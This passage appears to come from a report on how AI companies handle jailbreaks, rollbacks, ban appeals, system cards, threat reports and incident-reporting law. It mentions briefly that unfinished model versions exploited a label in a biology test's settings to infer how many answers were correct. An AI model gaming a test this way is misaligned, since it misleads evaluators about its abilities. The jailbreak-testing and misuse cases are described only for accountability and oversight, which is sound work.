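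Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools directs staff towards the ones that add to what attackers can already do. But if several companies' models can all be jailbroken to do the same dangerous thing, each company can cite the others' models as existing tools and rate its own jailbreak as harmless. The scale also covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic excludes ordinary fraud and scams from these classifiers, so the chat service would need its own way to rate a jailbreak that produces romance scams.

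New jailbreaks can appear at any hour, and people share them quickly. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme to investigate them and is working with other companies on a common system for rating them. Anthropic announced a team to monitor its main reporting channels day and night, and invited researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable through the bug-reporting service HackerOne. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed their severity. By the release of Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for that version.

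### Rolling back a release

When a fix will take too long, a developer can return to an earlier version. This is fairly simple if the fault is in a new classifier and the company has kept the old one ready to use. Returning to an older model is a harder choice, because its weaknesses come back too. If OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, attackers would lose a much more capable tool, but the replacement would be easier to jailbreak.

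A company can do less harm to innocent users if it builds narrower controls in advance. Anthropic lacked them when it suspended Fable for everyone in June. With such controls, staff at the chat service might be able to turn off one tool, such as automatic messaging, or tighten the classifier only for new accounts.

Attackers also keep any answers they obtained before a rollback. After closing a jailbreak, staff should search their records for earlier uses and investigate the accounts involved. If the chat service keeps conversations for 30 days and a jailbreak has circulated for three months, they can search only the most recent third of that period.

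### Appeals and later corrections

Anthropic lets programmers report mistaken blocks within Claude Code, lets people on its website mark a fallback as wrong, and has an appeal form for blocked API requests. It says it uses these reports to adjust the classifiers.

User reports alone are a poor guide to how often a safeguard makes mistakes. A programmer whose work is interrupted several times a day is more likely to complain than someone who gets one strange refusal and closes the window. Scammers can also appeal, and may falsely claim to be novelists. The chat service should therefore review a random sample of blocked conversations as well as the appeals.

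Developers should run the same tests when they relax a safeguard as when they tighten one. Before the chat service allows more love letters, staff should rerun the scam requests that the classifier used to block and have someone try to get around the new version. A drop in customer complaints would not show whether the change also helps scammers.

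## What companies publish about misuse and testing

Staff at the invented chat service can look up how many conversations they blocked last week and how many of those blocks were mistakes. Customers, researchers and scam victims know only what the company publishes, and much of that is voluntary. Large developers mainly produce four kinds of document:

| Document | What it contains | Main readers | How often | What it usually leaves out |
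|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Tests, risks and safeguards of one model | Customers, researchers, regulators | With each major model | The test prompts, and how many real users misuse the model |
| Threat report | Selected operations that the company stopped | Other companies, security staff, governments | Every few months | The total number of cases, and the full conversations |
| Transparency figures | Counts of bans, appeals, child-safety reports or government requests | The public and journalists | Usually every six months | The reasons for bans, and the number of users |
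| Report to an authority | Details of one user or incident | Police, regulators, child-protection bodies | When something happens | The public sees a count at most |

OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024 to help other companies and the public recognise similar threats. Google's threat tracker covers the copying of models. Microsoft's yearly transparency report includes counts of the company's own work, such as nearly 2,500 reviews of AI products.

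The public knows much less about Grok from its maker. The best-known counts of its sexualised images came from outsiders.

### Bans, appeals and child-safety reports

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as in the half-year before:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
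|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The first row comes from Anthropic (2025), published in February, and the second from Anthropic (2025), published in August. The third row uses Anthropic's figures as quoted in *Public Data. Public Sources*, No AI Lockout's campaign page about account restrictions.

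These figures don't show whether misuse rose eightfold. Anthropic doesn't split the total by reason, so it combines bans for fraud with bans for signing up from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. In August 2025, the hub described bans for breaking the Usage Policy. By July 2026, the description also covered Anthropic's terms of service and its rules on supported regions. If Anthropic began to count more kinds of ban, part of the rise comes from the change in definition.

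Fake accounts opened in bulk probably contribute too, but the examples Anthropic has described are far too small to explain the rise. Anthropic links one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts to Alibaba and another of 5,380 to Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Together, the two pools would make up less than 0.1% of the bans.

The share of successful appeals is a poor estimate of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts. If the people who didn't appeal would have won as often as those who did, the number is about 1.2 million. The true number is probably in between, since someone who runs many fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. Anthropic could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody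 appealed.

Companies also publish how many reports they send to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that passes reports of child sexual abuse material to the police. US law requires online services to report such material once they know about it. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 for the same period.

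OpenAI's count is more than eight times as high, but neither company publishes the number of users or uploads needed to calculate a rate. OpenAI explained in an earlier edition that it may send several reports about the same user or item and that the total includes additions to previous reports, so the count isn't the number of offenders either.

About 84% of Anthropic's reports to NCMEC came from hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. The reports therefore mostly reflect what people uploaded, not what Claude produced. Google also publishes how many reports it sends to NCMEC, but as of December 2025 it didn't say how many involved AI, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

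OpenAI's page also lists government requests for user data, including 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. It doesn't give the total number of banned accounts or the number of users OpenAI referred to the police on its own initiative. The second figure would help the public see how often the company has made such referrals since the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

### Reading the GPT-6 Astra system card

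OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and updated it on three dates that month. On 9 September, it explained the limits of its alignment tests more fully and removed a chart to reduce confusion. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the test. A log at the top of the card records these changes, which is good practice, but readers need an old copy to see the earlier medical scores.

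Developers who correct a card may not correct shorter accounts of it. OpenAI added a sentence to one card's overview about the limits of a result on misaligned behaviour, but its separate summary gives the same result without that sentence.

The card is most informative on jailbreaks, where OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals. A reader can use them to estimate the size of a test. If a model refuses a share *p* of the prompts and the interval extends a distance *h* to either side, the number of prompts is roughly:

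*n* ≈ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *h*²

For GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity result, *p* is 0.59 and *h* is 0.051, which gives about 360 prompts. Astra's interval gives about 330, so its failure rate of 8.5% corresponds to roughly 30 successful attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the two refusal rates without the intervals, so readers can't make this estimate from that page.

OpenAI left out its production safeguards when it ran these jailbreak tests and its tests on difficult requests from real use. Outsiders can't reproduce those conditions because they can't turn the safeguards off.

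OpenAI also warns readers not to compare scores across cards. The older models' scores in the Astra card may differ from those OpenAI first published, because OpenAI may have tested later versions of those models.

Outsiders can check only some of these results. Anyone with access to Astra could rerun a public test such as HealthBench. SecureBio ran the biology tests that appear under its name, and it has since published its own report on a later model. Readers have to trust OpenAI on the private jailbreak prompts. They also can't question the four private companies that found no serious jailbreak, because OpenAI doesn't name them.

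Other claims may become easier to check over time. OpenAI withholds the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into because their users may still be at risk. Once the software's makers fix the flaws and describe them, other researchers could at least confirm that the flaws existed.

The part about safeguards is a public summary of a longer internal report. OpenAI's leaders had the full report when they judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Readers can see which measures OpenAI uses but can't fully reconstruct how the leaders decided.

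OpenAI reports some facts that count against its own tests. It retired one biology test partly because unfinished versions of the model had used a label left in the test's settings to infer how many correct answers to expect. If OpenAI had wanted only to advertise its model, it could have dropped the test without explanation.

### Reading Anthropic's September 2026 threat report

Many of the operations described earlier come from one Anthropic threat report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and does not say how many investigations it chose them from. For example, the report includes a studio that ran thousands of AI dating personas, but does not give the number of such businesses Anthropic closed in those months.

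Anthropic comes closest to reporting a total in biology. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial, and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm as well as benefit. This suggests that worrying projects are a minority even in a group Anthropic had reason to suspect, though the finding would be more useful if Anthropic had said how many there were.

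Only one case in the report, about distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos model. This doesn't prove that the newer safeguards work, because the report covers nine months and the public could use Fable for only about two of them. The report also excludes any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

In the section on weapons, "disrupted" means that Anthropic banned every account it could link to the people involved, which it says shut down the whole operation. But the rocket builders in Yemen had already made a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude, so the bans couldn't stop the weapons programme.

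Anthropic also uses different phrases for different degrees of certainty about who was responsible:

- It attributes the distillation campaigns to particular Chinese laboratories "with high confidence".
- It calls its view of the espionage group GTG-20006 consistent with public reports about Midnight Blizzard, so part of the case rests on other people's evidence.
- It says it can't attribute work on an anti-torpedo system to a specific organisation, though it thinks the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer.
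- It reports that a Russian drone team claimed to have state funding, and adds that it couldn't verify this.

These distinctions help, but readers mostly have to trust the judgements. They can check more of the technical evidence. Anthropic published web addresses and the names of ten of the dating apps, which security staff can look for in their own records.

GTG-20006 broke into at least three firms that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to its own servers. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's account supports what Anthropic says about the method, but it doesn't confirm how much of the work Claude did, which only Anthropic's records can show.

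Anthropic's interests matter most in the section on distillation, where it accuses its competitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that the accusations appeared alongside a US intelligence advisory about six Chinese firms, and that Beijing rejected the advisory's claims. Anthropic gives detailed counts, including more than 151 million exchanges between May and July that it attributes to Alibaba. Newspaper readers can't check such a figure because that would take an independent auditor with access to the records.

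### What the law requires

The main AI laws cover only the most powerful models and are mostly about disasters. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶, and their heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

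| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| Testing | Developers must evaluate models, including with adversarial tests | Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and follow it | Much like California |
| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days under the code | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
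| Publication | Full reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets summaries where needed | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much like California |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU has the strongest powers to check what companies tell it. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, the European Commission can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them, and order companies to reduce risks. Before August 2026, it could only talk with developers about their compliance. The Commission says it received information from developers during that year and held technical discussions about improving their practices.

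The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed. The code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

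A developer that follows the code must look for serious incidents in news reports and research as well as its own records. The developer's report to the authorities must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The developer then sends updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

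California's SB 53 lets developers choose which tests to run. This suits a field whose methods change quickly, but a company can limit what it has to do by promising little. Developers can include the information the law requires in a system card, so SB 53 makes part of a voluntary practice mandatory. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Ordinary misuse mostly falls outside these rules. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must report harm from such a risk, along with some cases of stolen model weights, loss of control and deception by a model. A romance scam does far less harm than this definition requires. The espionage by GTG-20006 probably isn't covered either, because people chose the targets and SB 53's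 provision on cyberattacks concerns models that act without meaningful human oversight.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes the death of one person, or serious harm to someone's health or to property, if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. A killing that a chatbot helped someone plan could therefore count in Europe but not in California. The developer would still have to decide whether the conversation had contributed to the death.

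*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. Regulators would learn more from these near misses, because disasters are rare. But if every successful jailbreak counted as a near miss, companies might send thousands of reports that nobody had time to read.

Older laws cover some everyday misuse. These include the American duty to report child abuse material and the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to publish figures on how they moderate content. But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of its chat service. None of these laws would require the invented chat service to publish how many romance scams it finds.

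### Reasons to withhold detail

Some details would help attackers, such as a working jailbreak or the exact score at which a classifier blocks a request. OpenAI keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks secret because they describe how different attackers might carry them out.

Privacy is another reason. In its threat report, Anthropic withheld the biologists' names, institutions and countries, and in some cases the agents and techniques. Anthropic doesn't claim that these working scientists meant harm. Its head of threat intelligence told the New York Times that the company didn't know whether one project, on the chikungunya virus, was meant to produce a weapon. Naming someone on such evidence could ruin an innocent person's career.

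Companies also want to protect trade secrets and avoid giving material to people who might sue them. EU guidance says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

Critics answer that companies withhold much more than these reasons justify. The details that Fazelpour and colleagues ask for about red-teaming exercises, such as who set the targets, wouldn't help anyone write a jailbreak. The same is true of the number of bans for fraud, the number of investigations behind a threat report, and the share of appeals that staff have yet to decide.

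The critics are right about most of these figures, but publishing a breakdown of bans could help attackers. If Anthropic reported that its bans for biological misuse had fallen from 40 to 2, someone might conclude that a new way of avoiding detection worked. Anthropic could reduce this risk by publishing ranges for small categories or by waiting six months before publishing. The risk is much smaller for common misuse such as spam, where the totals are large and reveal little about any one method.

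Secrecy also hurts the companies. While the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats stay private, OpenAI can't show the public that it followed its own rule for calling the police, even if it did.

### Redaction, sharing and audits

SB 53 lets a developer remove information from the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than an unexplained gap because the public knows that something is missing and an investigator can ask for it later.

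Companies can also share details privately with those who can act on them. Anthropic, for example, sent only Apple and Google the evidence of how the fake dating apps avoided review in their stores. Publishing it could have let other fraudsters copy the method. Private sharing helps stop an operation, but it doesn't let the public judge how well the company did.

Audits come closest to solving that problem. An auditor can examine prompts, conversations and internal policies, then publish a conclusion without revealing them. OpenAI already gives some outsiders part of this access, for example by showing its biology scenarios to selected experts.

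Whether outside testing makes a company accountable depends on who controls the results. A firm that OpenAI hires without naming can help find faults, but it can't warn the public if OpenAI ignores them. An auditor should be able to choose its own tests and publish its findings after removing dangerous details. The EU's AI Office has the power to evaluate models without an invitation, which makes it more independent than most private testers.

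### Checking a published rate

An accurate figure can mislead when it is repeated outside its original document. The text of *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (Jengar, 2026) correctly gives the figure as 560 of the 832 accounts that Anthropic analysed. But Anthropic had picked those accounts from its cyber cases, and it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone. The headline therefore applies a finding about a small, selected group to all banned accounts.

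A reader can avoid most such mistakes by asking six questions. Here are the answers for two of the figures above:

| Question | Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks | Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| What is the denominator? | Roughly 350 prompts, judging by the intervals | Anthropic gives no number of active accounts |
| Which period does it cover? | Tests for the release on 3 September 2026 | January to June 2026 |
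| What were the instructions? | OpenAI told attacker models to get past the refusals of GPT models | This is not a test, but the rules include the usage policy, terms of service and regional limits |
| Who or what was the judge? | OpenAI doesn't name it beside the result | Anthropic, using its own detection and monitoring |
| How many attempts were allowed? | The prompts were fixed, so attackers couldn't adapt to Astra's answers | One person can open and lose many accounts |
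| Which safeguards were in force? | Only the model's own refusals | Anthropic doesn't list the checks on new accounts during the period |

For a count of bans, these questions reveal that a rise could come from more misuse, more users, stricter rules or better detection.

Companies can answer these questions briefly. The chat service could write: "In November 2026, our red team imitated romance scammers and wrote 300 requests. We sent each request once to our current model, with the outer classifier switched off. Our automatic judge flagged 36 answers as harmful. It catches about 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags about 5% of harmless ones."
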